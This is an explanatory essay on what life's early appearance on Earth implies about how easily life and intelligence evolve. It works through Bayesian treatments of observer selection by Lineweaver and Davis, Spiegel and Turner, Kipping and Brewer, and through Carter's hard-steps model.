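# Life's early start on Earth as evidence about how hard life and intelligence are to evolve

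## The inference from early life to easy life

Life appeared early in Earth's history. The planet formed a little under 4.6 billion years ago, impacts from space battered it for several hundred million years afterwards, and microbes have lived on it for at least 3.7 billion years. Nobody knows how life arose from non-living matter, a process called abiogenesis, and nobody has found life anywhere else. The date of abiogenesis is therefore one of the few pieces of evidence about how difficult it was.

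Many scientists have inferred from life's early start on Earth that life was likely to arise. They reason that improbable events usually take a long time to happen, whereas life appeared quickly, and that other planets like the early Earth have therefore probably produced life too. The same style of reasoning applies to intelligence, which took far longer to appear. Forecasters of artificial intelligence have used it too, because human intelligence is a product of evolution.

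The astronomer Carl Sagan gave the argument its best-known form. In *The Origin of Life in a Cosmic Context* (1974), he compared the oldest reasonably convincing traces of microbes, then dated to about 3.4 or 3.5 billion years ago, with evidence from lunar rocks that catastrophic impacts continued until 3.9 or 4.0 billion years ago. That left a few hundred million years at most for life to begin, and he concluded that an origin so fast was probably easy. He found some support in laboratory experiments that produce amino acids and other organic molecules within days, though he granted that making the ingredients is not the same as making life. In *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996), he repeated the argument ("as soon as conditions permit, up it pops!") but conceded that it was a plausibility argument resting on a single example. He also asked whether the same analysis applied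 to intelligence, and noted that life had existed for almost 4 billion years before anything like a technical civilisation emerged.

Scientific American's *The Cosmos Might Be Mostly Devoid of Life* answers Sagan with the objection that a sample of one has no statistical significance. That is too strong. A single observation is evidence whenever the rival hypotheses give it different probabilities. Take a traveller at a bus stop in a strange town, who thinks it equally likely that the buses run every five minutes or once an hour. Those even odds are the prior, the probabilities before the data come in. A bus turns up within five minutes. The likelihood of each hypothesis is the probability it gives to that observation: 1 for the five-minute service, 1/12 for the hourly one. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood, and rescaling so that the results add up to 1, gives the posterior, the probabilities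 after taking the data into account. The frequent service now has a probability of 12/13, or about 92 per cent, on the strength of one bus. (The word "likelihood" is easy to misread, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* calls it an unfortunate choice. It refers to the probability of the data given the hypothesis, never the other way round.)

Early life looks like the bus that came at once. Whether the comparison holds depends on how the observation reached the observer.

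### Existence and its date

*A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, opens with the example of a fishing net. If the net cannot hold small fish, a catch of a hundred large ones is no evidence that the pond lacks small ones. An observation selection effect is a similar bias that comes from the observer instead of the equipment, because nobody can observe a situation that contains no observers. For example, all of a person's direct ancestors lived long enough to have children, which would be true even if most of their contemporaries had died in infancy.

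The existence of life on Earth is evidence of this sort. Whether one suitable planet in ten produces observers or only one in a billion does, a large enough universe will contain observers, and all of them will find that life arose on their own planet. Bostrom adds that a telepathic survey of every intelligent species in the cosmos would not help, because every species would give the same answer.

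The existence of observers does count against a per-planet chance so small that they would be unlikely to arise anywhere. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) illustrates this with a universe of a million suitable planets. In that universe, the fact that somebody exists is strong evidence against chances far below one in a million per planet, but it barely helps distinguish one in a thousand from one in ten.

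*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) dissents, arguing that the likelihoods should be calculated from the standpoint of the time before life began, when the Earth was an ordinary lifeless planet and no observer selection had yet taken place. With equal priors, the presence of life on Earth alone then gives a probability above 0.91 that abiogenesis typically takes much less time than a planet stays habitable. An outsider who had chosen the Earth in advance and then watched life appear could draw that conclusion, but nobody chose it that way. The Earth's inhabitants study it because life arose there, and if life had arisen only on some other planet, its inhabitants would be studying that one. Philosophers still dispute how to describe the evidence in such cases, but most work on life's early start assumes that the existence of life on Earth is, by itself, very weak evidence about how easily life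 arises.

The date of life's origin could add evidence about how easily life arises. Observers are bound to find that life arose on their planet, but it is much less obvious that they must find it arose quickly. If observers can also evolve after a slow start, then hypotheses about the difficulty of life can differ in how probable they make a quick one.

### A lottery for planets

*Does the Rapid Appearance of Life on Earth Suggest that Life is Common...?* (Lineweaver and Davis, 2002) turned this inference into a calculation. It first divided the Earth's 4.566 billion years into periods of frustration, biogenesis (its word for abiogenesis) and life.

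Frustration is the time when life could not start or could not last. Earth's surface was molten at first, and later the largest impacts surrounded the planet with vaporised rock at 2,000 kelvin for thousands of years at a time. Estimates of when the last sterilising impact happened ranged from 4.44 to 3.7 billion years ago, so Lineweaver and Davis put the length of this period at 0.5 ± 0.4 billion years. Carbon isotopes in old rocks suggested that life existed more than 3.85 billion years ago. Because older rocks are scarce, Lineweaver and Davis estimated that life has existed for 4.0 billion years. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) uses 4.2 billion years.

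Abiogenesis must have happened between the time Earth became habitable and the earliest evidence of life. That gap is about 100 million years, with an upper error of 500 million, so abiogenesis took at most 600 million years. If life began on the surface, where any sterilising impact would have reached it, the limit falls to about 25 million years. If it began around a hydrothermal vent or in rock far below ground, it would have been sheltered from the bombardment, and only the 600-million-year limit applies.

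The model itself is a daily lottery with an unknown chance q of winning on any one day. A gambler who loses twice and wins on the third day has some evidence about q: it is more likely to be near one third than near one hundredth, and it is unlikely to be close to 1. In the planetary version a "day" is the period within which life got started on Earth, 600 million years on the looser limit, and q is the chance that a planet like the early Earth produces life within one such period. (Later authors mostly work with the abiogenesis rate, written λ, the chance per billion years that life starts on such a planet. It does the same job without chopping time into blocks.)

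To represent the selection effect, Lineweaver and Davis interview winners only. They imagine a group of gamblers who have all won at least once within N days, and draw one of them at random. He turns out to have won within the first n days. Now (1 − q)^n is the chance of losing n times in a row, so 1 − (1 − q)^n is the chance of at least one win in n days. Among everybody who has won by day N, the share who had already won by day n is therefore

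[1 − (1 − q)^n] / [1 − (1 − q)^N].

This fraction is the likelihood of q, and it increases with q, as two cases from the paper show. If q is 0.30, 93 per cent of Earth-like planets have life by the Earth's present age, and 32 per cent of those had it within the first 600 million years. If q is 0.03, only 20 per cent have life by that age, and 14 per cent of those had it that early. A random inhabitant is therefore more than twice as likely to find that life began early on their planet if q is 0.30 than if it is 0.03.

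For their headline figure they set n = 1 and N = 2, meaning that life began in the first period and, they assume, could have begun as late as the second. The likelihood is then q/(2q − q²) = 1/(2 − q). It is near 1/2 when q is close to 0 and rises to 1 when q equals 1. The lower value is 1/2 because, if life hardly ever starts but did start in one of two periods, either period is equally likely. On these assumptions, the early date therefore favours inevitable life over vanishingly rare life by a factor of two at most.

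A posterior also needs a prior, and this calculation uses a flat one, which treats all values of q between 0 and 1 as equally probable. The area under 1/(2 − q) from 0 to 1 is ln 2, so the posterior density is 1/[(2 − q) ln 2]. Five per cent of the posterior lies below q = 2 − 2^0.95, or about 0.068, where ln[2/(2 − q)] equals 0.05 ln 2. The chance of life within two periods is 1 − (1 − q)², which is 0.13 at q = 0.068. The published result is therefore that, on planets like the Earth that are older than roughly a billion years, the probability of life having started is above 13 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, and later critics have objected that this number depends more on the flat prior than on the date of life's appearance.

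The formula contains no years, so its result depends heavily on N, the number of periods that abiogenesis could have taken. In a shorter paper, *What can rapid terrestrial biogenesis tell us about life in the universe?*, Lineweaver and Davis give limits of 36 per cent for the chance of life within four periods when N = 4, and 85 per cent within ten when N = 10. If life started within the limit of 25 million years and could have started up to 600 million years later, N is 25, and the same arithmetic puts the chance of life within those 25 periods above 99 per cent.

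At N = 1, by contrast, the likelihood is 1 for every value of q, so the date provides no evidence about q. The same problem arises at the bus stop if the report of a short wait comes from a passenger on the bus who would have given up and walked after five minutes. That passenger must have had a short wait, whichever timetable the buses follow.

Lineweaver and Davis's 13 per cent applies to planets with the same q as the Earth. The number of inhabited planets also depends on how many such planets there are, so they did not conclude that life is common. They thought it plausible that there are many, because the Earth does not look exceptional in its mass, orbit or chemistry. But if the reactions that lead to life are extremely sensitive to some unknown peculiarity of the early Earth, the planets that share its q may be rare near-copies of it. Life could then be rare even though it starts readily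 on those planets. Kipping gives the same warning, although his conclusion about rapid abiogenesis is much firmer. The figure also does not cover intelligence, which Lineweaver and Davis suspected might be rare even where life is not.

### Whether life had to start early

This inference assumes, as Lineweaver and Davis acknowledge, that observers do not require a rapid start to life. They describe one way this assumption could be false. The heat pulses and rapid cooling after large impacts may have been necessary for life to form, although scientists usually treat the early bombardment as an obstacle to life. If they were necessary, life could start only during the bombardment, and every inhabited planet would have had an early start, however rare such planets are.

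The physicist Flambaum (2003), in *Comment on "Does the rapid appearance of life on Earth..."*, gave a different reason for doubting this inference. He argued that the path from the simplest life to humans runs through a series of crucial steps. If there are m steps, and step i has probability λᵢ per unit of time and takes time tᵢ, the probability of completing the whole chain is roughly the product of all the terms λᵢtᵢ. The λs are constants, so for a fixed total time t, the product is largest when all the steps take equal time. For example, splitting 4 billion years evenly between two steps gives 2 × 2 = 4, while splitting them into 1 and 3 billion gives 1 × 3 = 3. The most likely successful history therefore gives every step, including the first, the same share of time, t/m.

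The rate of abiogenesis, λ₁, does not affect that division. If it were a trillion times smaller, far fewer planets would complete the chain, but those that did would still show an early start. Flambaum compared t/m with Lineweaver and Davis's dates and inferred that there were about ten steps. In his view, the early date is evidence about how many steps led to humans, but hardly any evidence about how likely life is to start.

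His list of steps is loose. It includes the cell nucleus and many-celled bodies, but also molluscs, fish, amphibians and reptiles, which look more like stages in one particular evolutionary path than requirements for any observer. Lineweaver and Davis (2003) made a related complaint in their reply, *On the Nonobservability of Recent Biogenesis*: "if you are not going anywhere, then no steps are crucial."

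Their main answer was that the selection effect doesn't require life to have started quickly. They agreed that observers cannot find a recent origin of life in their own past, since observers take billions of years to evolve. But if life had started a billion years later than it did, observers would also have appeared a billion years later, and would measure the Earth's age as 5.566 billion years. A long evolution guarantees a long gap between the first life and the first observers, but it doesn't limit how long the planet was lifeless beforehand.

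They admitted that this did not entirely convince even them, and said that was why they computed results for a range of N. In their terms, Flambaum was insisting on N = 1, while they had chosen N = 2 to keep the extra time small. They also pointed to the time the Earth has left, which they put at 2 billion years, give or take 1 billion. They used an analysis by the economist Robin Hanson, which implies that a planet that completes a chain of difficult steps should have about as much time left as the hardest step took. Ten difficult steps in 4 billion years would leave roughly 0.4 billion, well short of their estimate. And if abiogenesis took only 0.1 billion years, it was probably one of the easier steps. They called this evidence marginal because the uncertainties were so wide.

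Brewer criticized their prior but was sympathetic to them on this point. One can imagine a planet where life arises after 5 billion years and intelligent observers discover this after 8 billion, and it may be informative that humans do not live on such a planet. But Earth could not have been one if its habitable window, the period during which it can support life, lasts only about 5 to 6 billion years.

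## How much the early date can show

The central question in the dispute with Flambaum was how late life could have started on a planet that still produced observers. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life’s early emergence on Earth*, included that latest date explicitly in their calculation. In their model, a planet is at first too hostile for life. Life can then start at a constant rate λ until conditions no longer allow it. Observers need at least a certain minimum time to evolve from the first life, so a planet of the Earth's present age, about 4.5 billion years, can have observers only if life began at least that minimum time ago.

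Two lengths of time settle the result. Δt1 is the longest that life can have taken to appear once the Earth was habitable. Δt2 is the longest it could have taken while still leaving room for observers. At a constant rate λ, the chance that nothing has happened after a time t is exp(−λt), so among planets where life starts within Δt2, the share where it starts within Δt1 is

[1 − exp(−λΔt1)] / [1 − exp(−λΔt2)].

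This is the winners-only lottery again, with continuous time instead of days. If λ is very large, the fraction is close to 1. If λ is very small, the start is equally likely to fall anywhere within Δt2, so the fraction is Δt1/Δt2, and reducing λ further doesn't change it. The early date is therefore equally probable at rates of one in a thousand and one in a trillion per billion years, and can't help us choose between them.

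The Bayes factor, the number of times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another, is therefore at most about Δt2/Δt1, the time life could have taken to appear divided by the time it did take. Spiegel and Turner calculated this for four cases. In a hypothetical one, life appears within 10 million years and could have taken 3 billion, which gives a factor of 300, but they stressed that no direct evidence puts the origin of life so early. In two conservative cases, life takes up to 800 million years and could have taken only 900 million, either because the right conditions soon disappear or because observers need 3.1 billion years to evolve. Both give a factor of 1.1. In the optimistic case, life appears within 200 million years and could have taken 3 billion, which gives a factor of 15. By one common convention, a factor of 10 or less is no strong reason to prefer either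 hypothesis, and the optimistic case is only slightly above that threshold.

The optimistic case also assumes that observers could evolve within 1 billion years of the first life, though on Earth they took nearly 4 billion. If they needed 3.1 billion years, the factor would fall from 15 to 4.5, even though the fossil record would be the same. Spiegel and Turner add that observers probably become more likely the longer life has existed. That would weaken the evidence again, because planets where life started early would then produce a disproportionate share of observers.

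### What the prior contributes

Lineweaver and Davis's lower limit of 13 per cent on the chance that a planet produces life within two periods comes mostly from their flat prior on q, the chance of life in one period. Five per cent of that prior lies below q = 0.05, and a planet with q = 0.05 has a chance of 1 − 0.95², or just under 10 per cent, of producing life within two periods. The prior alone therefore gives a lower limit of about 10 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The early start of life, which contributes a Bayes factor of at most 2, raises that limit to 13 per cent.

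A flat prior assumes more than it appears to. It gives a probability of only one in a million that q is below one in a million, and nobody knows enough chemistry to be that sure. Brewer, who had made this objection in 2008, worked instead with the average waiting time for life and used a log-uniform prior, which gives every order of magnitude the same probability. He assumed that Earth became habitable 4.3 billion years ago and that life started 250 million years later. With those figures, the observed date is only about six times more probable under the best-fitting waiting time than under an extremely long one, so Brewer considered humans only "moderately lucky" if life is that rare.

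A log-uniform prior needs a lower limit, however, and the choice of limit affects the result. Spiegel and Turner tried three lower limits for λ, in units of one per billion years. If every star has one Earth-like planet, 10⁻³ corresponds roughly to life on one planet in 200, 10⁻¹¹ to life once in our galaxy, and 10⁻²² to life once in the observable universe. They also tried a prior uniform in λ and one uniform in 1/λ, the average waiting time. The table shows the results for the optimistic case, using their likelihood and an upper limit of 1,000 for every prior.

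| Prior | Probability that λ is below 1, before the data | After the data |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform in λ | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Log-uniform, floor 10⁻³ | 50% | 9% |
| Log-uniform, floor 10⁻¹¹ | 79% | 24% |
| Log-uniform, floor 10⁻²² | 88% | 38% |
| Uniform in 1/λ, floor 10⁻³ | 99.9% | 99.4% |

(For the second row Spiegel and Turner report about 12 per cent, but direct integration of their formula gives 9.)

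In every row, the early date shifts the odds towards faster rates by a factor of 6 to 12. The prior determines nearly everything else. Spiegel and Turner preferred the log-uniform prior because they thought it best represented not knowing even the order of magnitude of λ, but no observation establishes what its lower limit should be.

The slow rates, those below 1, also include some that would still leave the universe full of life, because a planet with λ = 1 has a 95 per cent chance of producing life within 3 billion years. With the lowest floor, though, most of the 38 per cent comes from rates below 10⁻³, at which life would be really rare. The probability of those rates starts at 76 per cent and falls to 32 per cent. Someone who began with that prior should be a good deal more hopeful after learning the date, but should still take seriously the possibility that life is very rare.

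### Kipping's minimum odds

Spiegel and Turner had to choose the time that observers need. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life’s Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, estimated it together with λ. He treats intelligence as a second process with its own unknown constant rate, which can begin only once life exists. Both processes must finish within the Earth's habitable window, T, which he sets at 5.304 billion years. He starts the window 4.404 billion years ago, when zircon crystals show that the Earth had liquid water, and ends it 0.9 billion years from now, when the brightening Sun will have caused carbon dioxide to fall too low for plants to survive. Unlike Spiegel and Turner, he does not require observers to have appeared by the Earth's present age, so if life starts late, observers can simply appear later, as Lineweaver and Davis had argued.

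He then compares fast abiogenesis with slow abiogenesis, on the assumption that intelligence is slow. The result has a simple geometrical explanation. Draw a graph with the time life takes to start on one axis and the further time intelligence takes on the other. If both processes are slow, the planets that complete both are spread evenly over a triangle with two sides of length T and an area of T²/2. The first trace of life appears at some time t after the window opens, but life itself began at an unknown moment before that. Each of the Earth's two waiting times is therefore uncertain by t, which places the Earth somewhere in a square of area t². The probability of landing in the square is 2t²/T². If life is fast, the successful planets all lie along one edge of the triangle, and the probability of landing in the right stretch of it is t/T. Dividing the second probability by the first gives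 odds in favour of fast abiogenesis of

T / (2t).

Without observer selection, the odds would be roughly T/t. The 2 appears because, when intelligence evolves slowly, it seldom appears in time on planets where life starts late, so early starts are over-represented among planets with observers. A longer formula covers cases where part of the square falls outside the triangle. Kipping calls these minimum odds because they rise if intelligence evolves faster. The same analysis gives odds of only about 3:2 that intelligence would rarely evolve again if Earth's history were rerun.

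As Kipping intended, these odds do not depend on a prior for the two rates, but they compare only the two extremes and start from even odds between them. Someone who already thought slow abiogenesis a hundred times more plausible than fast would still favour it after taking account of the 13:1 odds for fast. To cover the rates in between, Kipping proposes a prior on the chance that life starts in the window. It gives equal weight to chances above and below one half, and he regards it as objective. Yet it gives only about a one in 1,600 probability that the chance is below one in a million, which is a strong assumption about chemistry.

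Calling the odds a "minimum" also assumes that intelligence is a single step that could in principle happen quickly. If the path from the first life to observers instead always takes about 4.2 billion years, life has to start within the first 1.1 billion years of the window. Finding it within the first 0.2 billion then favours fast abiogenesis by a factor of about 5, compared with 13 from Kipping's formula. Several slow steps after the first life would also lower the odds.

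### How secure the dates are

The odds are sensitive to the date of the earliest life because t is in the denominator. Kipping updated the odds in 2025, and the table combines his two papers.

| Evidence | Age (billion years) | Minimum odds for fast abiogenesis |
|---|---|---|
| Microfossils, Western Australia | 3.465 | 2.8:1 |
| Stromatolites, Greenland | 3.7 | 3.8:1 (3:1 in his abstract) |
| Carbon in a zircon crystal | 4.1 | 8.7:1 |
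| Estimated age of LUCA | 4.2 | 13:1 |

The Australian microfossils are the oldest evidence that Kipping's 2020 paper describes as direct and undisputed, and *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (Endres, 2025) gives the same date. Stromatolites are layered structures that microbes build. The Greenland ones are 1 to 4 centimetres high and are in rock that heat and pressure have since altered. The zircon contains carbon with unusually little of the heavier isotope carbon-13. Living things leave that signature because they take up the lighter isotope more readily, but geologists disagree about whether life produced it here.

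Only the last date, the age of LUCA, takes the odds past 10:1, the usual threshold for strong evidence, and it comes from genetic differences rather than a fossil. LUCA is the last universal common ancestor of all life now on Earth. It was not the first living thing, so life must be older still. Quanta Magazine's *All Life on Earth Today Descended From a Single Cell. Meet LUCA* describes how a team led by Edmund Moody of the University of Bristol estimated its age in 2024. Mutations accumulate over time, so the number of genetic differences between two lineages gives a rough measure of how long ago they separated. Biologists usually calibrate this molecular clock with fossils of known age, but LUCA lived long before the oldest usable fossils. The team therefore used five genes that had been duplicated before LUCA, because the family trees of those genes go back further than LUCA itself.

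Patrick Forterre, who helped to organise the conference that gave LUCA its name, told Quanta Magazine that he found it very hard to imagine LUCA living more than 4 billion years ago. He thinks the Earth needed longer to cool after the impact that formed the Moon, and he doubts that anyone can infer how fast genes evolved so early. Luis Delaye, a biologist in Mexico, accepts that LUCA is very old, and several other analyses give roughly similar ages. But he doubts the team's reconstruction of LUCA as a complex cell with some 2,600 proteins. If LUCA was that complex, such a cell evolved in a couple of hundred million years, which some biologists think is too short.

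Kipping found that the result hardly depends on when the Earth's habitable window closes. With a LUCA date of 4.2 billion years, the odds never fall below 11:1. The odds depend much more on the date itself. The published 95 per cent range for LUCA runs from 4.09 to 4.33 billion years ago, and at the younger end his formula gives about 8:1. At 4 billion years, the oldest age that Forterre finds believable, it gives between 6:1 and 7:1. Kipping notes that the result is conditional on the LUCA date. The early date seems to favour fast abiogenesis by a factor of between 3 and 13 if his model of intelligence is right, and by less if evolution has a long minimum time.

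### Existence and date in one formula

In *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, Daniel Whitmire grants that life's early start proves nothing by itself, and argues instead from the fact that life exists on Earth. How long abiogenesis takes depends on chemistry, while how long a planet stays habitable depends mainly on its star, so he expects one to be much longer than the other. To check this reasoning, he compared the half-lives of about 3,000 radioactive nuclides with the length of a year and found only 38 between a tenth of a year and ten years. If abiogenesis takes much less time than a planet stays habitable, a planet like Earth will almost certainly produce life, but if it takes much longer, the chance is below one in ten. The ratio of these probabilities gives a Bayes factor above 10, from which he derives his figure of 0.91.

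The problem with this argument is that it would rule out rare life without any evidence from geology. The existence of life on Earth would count, by a factor of about a trillion, against the hypothesis that abiogenesis typically takes a trillion times longer than the habitable window. Brewer and colleagues reject similar reasoning because it has this kind of consequence. They imagine a woman, Alice, who has spent her whole life in a jail cell and has a log-uniform prior for the chance that a suitable planet produces life. If she treated her own existence as evidence in this way, she would become 99.9 per cent sure that the chance is above one in a thousand.

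Their own method asks for the probability that Alice exists and that she is also the one picked at random from all observers. The second condition cancels most of the advantage of crowded universes. Take N habitable planets, each with a window of length T, and measure time from the opening of the window. If life began at time a and the present is time p, the likelihood of λ is proportional to

[1 − exp(−NλT)] × [1 − exp(−λp)] / [1 − exp(−λT)] × λ exp(−λa) / [1 − exp(−λp)].

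The first factor is the probability that life arises on at least one of the N planets. The second is the share, among planets where life ever starts, on which it has started by now. The third is the probability that life started when it did, given that it has started by now. Brewer's 2008 paper used only the third factor, and a simplified version of Kipping's likelihood contains the last two. The formulas differ only in which facts they take as given.

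When λ, the rate at which life arises, is small, the last two factors multiply to a constant, 1/T. The first factor begins to fall only when λ is so low that life would probably not have arisen anywhere. With a million planets, as in their example, and a window of 10 billion years, that happens at around 10⁻⁷ per billion years. With more planets, it happens at a lower rate. Between that rate and about 0.1 per billion years, the likelihood is almost flat. If life started after 0.5 billion years, as they assume, the best-supported rate is 2 per billion years. Its likelihood is only about seven times that of rates in the flat region, so the early date doesn't rule out rare life. Their derivation gives every inhabited planet the same number of observers, whenever its life began, which they admit may be unrealistic. If planets with early life end up with more observers, the early date is weaker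 evidence than this calculation implies.

### Why a second origin would be stronger evidence

Finding still older traces of life would help, but with diminishing returns. *On the Rate of Abiogenesis from a Bayesian Informatics Perspective* (Chen and Kipping, 2018) shows that an earlier date adds almost no information once the time life took to appear is far shorter than the average wait at the fastest rate chemistry allows. So early a start is then improbable at every permitted rate, and an even earlier date reduces all the likelihoods in the same proportion. For example, if life could start no faster than once per 100 million years on average and had 3 billion years available, no date could favour fast abiogenesis by more than a factor of about 30. Chen and Kipping compared the search for older traces with laboratory work on the origin of life and a survey of planets around other stars for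 signs of life, and judged the survey the most direct way to measure λ.

A second example of life would be free of the selection effect that flattens the likelihood, because observers must find life on their own planet but need not find that it also arose elsewhere. Spiegel and Turner illustrate this with Mars, which they suppose was habitable for half a billion years. If we found that life had arisen independently on Mars, the likelihood would gain a factor of 1 − exp(−0.5λ), with no denominator to cancel it. For small λ this factor is about λ/2, so each tenfold reduction in λ makes the discovery ten times less probable.

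With the floor at 10⁻²², including that factor in the optimistic case cuts the probability that λ is below 1 from 38 per cent to about 1 per cent, and the probability that it is below 10⁻³ from 32 per cent to less than one in 100,000. Raising the floor to 10⁻³ barely changes the 1 per cent figure, so the choice of floor, which dominated the earlier results, no longer matters much.

The calculation assumes that λ is the same for both planets and that neither planet seeded the other. Martian microbes related to those on Earth would suggest that life had travelled between the planets, so we would still know of only one origin. Evidence that life had started twice on Earth would also avoid the selection effect, since observers need only one origin. Failing to find a second origin on Earth shows less, because the first life may have changed the chances of life starting again.

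## Carter's hard steps and why they make early life less informative

Life started early in Earth's habitable window, but intelligence appeared late. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that this late arrival is evidence that intelligence hardly ever evolves. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) rejects his conclusion but sets out his reasoning premise by premise.

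Carter started from a coincidence. Intelligence took about 5 billion years to appear on Earth, and the Sun will burn hydrogen for about 10 billion years in total, which he took as the habitable window. These times are within a factor of two of each other, but they should be unrelated, because evolution's pace depends on biology and a star's lifetime depends on nuclear physics.

He then asked how long evolution would typically need to produce intelligence if time were unlimited. If it needed much less time than the window, observers would usually find themselves on a young planet, and Carter could think of no reason for a long delay on Earth. If it needed about as long as the window, two unrelated processes would happen to take about the same time, which he thought implausible. He concluded that it typically needs far longer than the window. In that case, most planets never produce observers,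 and the few that do must do so before the window closes, often late in it. Observers should therefore expect to see this coincidence.

Carter's argument against a typical time of about 5 billion years for intelligence to evolve depends on a prior. That time would fit the Earth's history perfectly well. It seems unlikely only if we spread probability over many orders of magnitude, as a log-uniform prior does.

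The astrophysicist Mario Livio objected in 1999 that the two times may be linked. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues explain in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021) that complex life on land needs an ozone layer to block ultraviolet radiation, and the star may influence when that layer forms. If the star sets the pace of evolution in this way, there is no coincidence to explain, and intelligence could be common. Carter replied in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) that astrophysics does not easily explain why oxygen rose so late, and that living things probably drove the rise. He added that even if the Earth became suitable for complex life only in the last billion years, it has about a billion left. Intelligence would then have appeared halfway through a shorter window, and the coincidence would return.

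### Why difficulty disappears from the dates

In Carter's model, the path to intelligence includes n hard steps, which are required steps whose expected waiting time exceeds the habitable window. The path also includes easy steps, but they take so little time that the model can omit them.

Suppose that the hard steps must happen in order, and that step i happens at a constant rate λᵢ once the previous one is complete. The probability density for a history with steps at times x₁, x₂, …, xₙ is then the product of terms of the form

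λᵢ exp[−λᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁)].

Because the steps are hard, each λᵢT is small and every exponential is close to 1. The density is therefore about λ₁λ₂…λₙ for any ordered dates in the window T. Integrating over these dates gives the chance that a planet completes the chain, λ₁λ₂…λₙTⁿ/n!. Dividing the density by that chance gives the density among successful planets, n!/Tⁿ, which does not depend on the rates.

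That is also the density for n points dropped at random on a line of length T and then numbered from left to right. The points cut the line into n + 1 gaps, including one before the first point and one after the last, and by symmetry every gap has the same average length, T/(n + 1). As Flambaum argued, harder steps make successful planets rarer but don't change when the steps tend to occur on those planets. Kipping's triangle, with its two slow processes, is the case n = 2.

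In *The Great Filter* (1998), an essay on why the universe looks empty, Hanson illustrates this with a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks in order, by trial and error. The locks have one to five dials and take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to pick on average. The burglar succeeds in about one attempt in 10,000. In those rare successes, the two easy locks take an average of 35 seconds and 4.5 minutes, close to their usual times. The lock that would normally take an hour takes 12 minutes. The 10-hour and 100-hour locks each take a little over 14 minutes, and about 14 minutes are left at the end.

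The gaps are equal only on average. In this model every division of the time is equally likely, including the equal division that Flambaum described as the most likely successful history. Single gaps vary widely. With five hard steps, the standard deviation of a gap is about 85 per cent of its mean.

A similar model, also with a power of T, describes how mutations accumulate in cancer. A cancer typically needs six or seven hard mutations, according to *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). The paper also notes that some requirements are "try-once" steps, which succeed or fail permanently at a particular moment. A planet's initial composition might be one. Such steps make success rarer but don't increase n.

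### Counting the steps

The time left at the end of the habitable window gives an estimate of n, the number of hard steps. Carter first expected the Earth to stay habitable for about another 5 billion years, which suggested one or two hard steps. His candidates were the origin of the genetic code and the final development of the human brain. Later climate models reduced the remaining time to about 1 billion years. If the window is 5.5 billion years long and 1.1 billion remain, setting the expected remaining time, T/(n + 1), equal to 1.1 billion years gives n = 4.

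This estimate is very loose. If there are n hard steps, a successful planet has probability uⁿ of finishing them all within the first fraction u of the window. With seven steps and the Earth's u of about 0.8, 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent, of successful planets finish as early as the Earth did, so the time left is only weak evidence against seven. The Earth's finishing date is most likely with four or five steps, but only about twice as likely as with one step or twelve.

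Published estimates of the number of hard steps vary. In *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life* (2008), Watson applied Carter's model to a biosphere with about a billion years left and found that four steps fit best. Nautilus reports that he listed seven candidate steps, including the joining of separate replicating molecules into chromosomes and the origin of the genetic code. Carter's revised range was four to eight steps, and he favoured five or six. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite work by David Waltham in which models with up to 12 steps stay within the 95 per cent confidence interval.

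The fossil record is a second check on the model, because hard steps should be spread through the whole window. Carter's six steps are the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria (about 3.5 billion years ago), cells with nuclei (by 1.8 billion and perhaps 2.5 billion years ago), sexual reproduction (1.2 billion years ago), large animals (0.6 billion years ago) and human civilisation. Mills and colleagues surveyed such lists and found that the five most popular candidates are on average 0.84 billion years apart, with no gap shorter than about half a billion years. They accept that this spacing makes the model more plausible.

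The even spacing of the candidate steps is weaker support for the hard-steps model than it looks, since random points are rarely evenly spaced. If five points fall at random on a line of 5.5 billion years, all four gaps between them exceed half a billion years only about one time in ten. People also already knew the dates when they chose the candidates. The dates are an even weaker guide to the steps if catastrophes can undo a step. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022) found in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* that hard steps can then happen quickly or in clusters, so earlier counts of hard steps may be too low.

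### What later hard steps do to the evidence from early life

Lineweaver and Davis held that a later start to life would simply have meant later observers on an older Earth. That is true only if the planet stays habitable long enough. Suppose there are five hard steps in a habitable window of 5.5 billion years, and abiogenesis comes first. If life starts at once, the other four steps have the whole window. If it starts after 1 billion years, they have 4.5 billion, and the chance of completing them is (4.5/5.5)⁴, or 45 per cent, of the chance with an immediate start. If it starts after 3 billion years, the figure is 4 per cent. If abiogenesis is hard, life is as likely to start late in the window as early, but very few planets where it starts late produce observers. Observers on a planet with a limited habitable window should therefore expect to find that life started early there, even if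 abiogenesis is very rare.

The size of this effect follows from the random points. The chance that all n of them miss the first stretch of length t is (1 − t/T)ⁿ, so the chance that abiogenesis falls within that stretch is

1 − (1 − t/T)ⁿ.

If abiogenesis is easy, that chance is close to 1, so the Bayes factor in favour of easy life is about 1 divided by the formula's value. The table assumes that life started within 0.3 billion years and that the window is 5.5 billion years.

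| Hard steps, including abiogenesis | Chance that life starts this early | Factor favouring easy life | Share of successful planets that finish as early as the Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 18 | 80% |
| 2 | 11% | 9 | 64% |
| 5 | 24% | 4 | 33% |
| 7 | 32% | 3 | 21% |
| 10 | 43% | 2 | 11% |

With five hard steps instead of one, the factor by which the evidence favors easy life falls from about 18 to about 4. It stays at about 4 when the date of intelligence is added to the data. When t is short, the factor is roughly T/(nt) for n hard steps, so Kipping's minimum odds of T/(2t) correspond to n = 2. His odds of 13:1, based on the estimated age of LUCA, would fall to between 5:1 and 6:1 with five hard steps.

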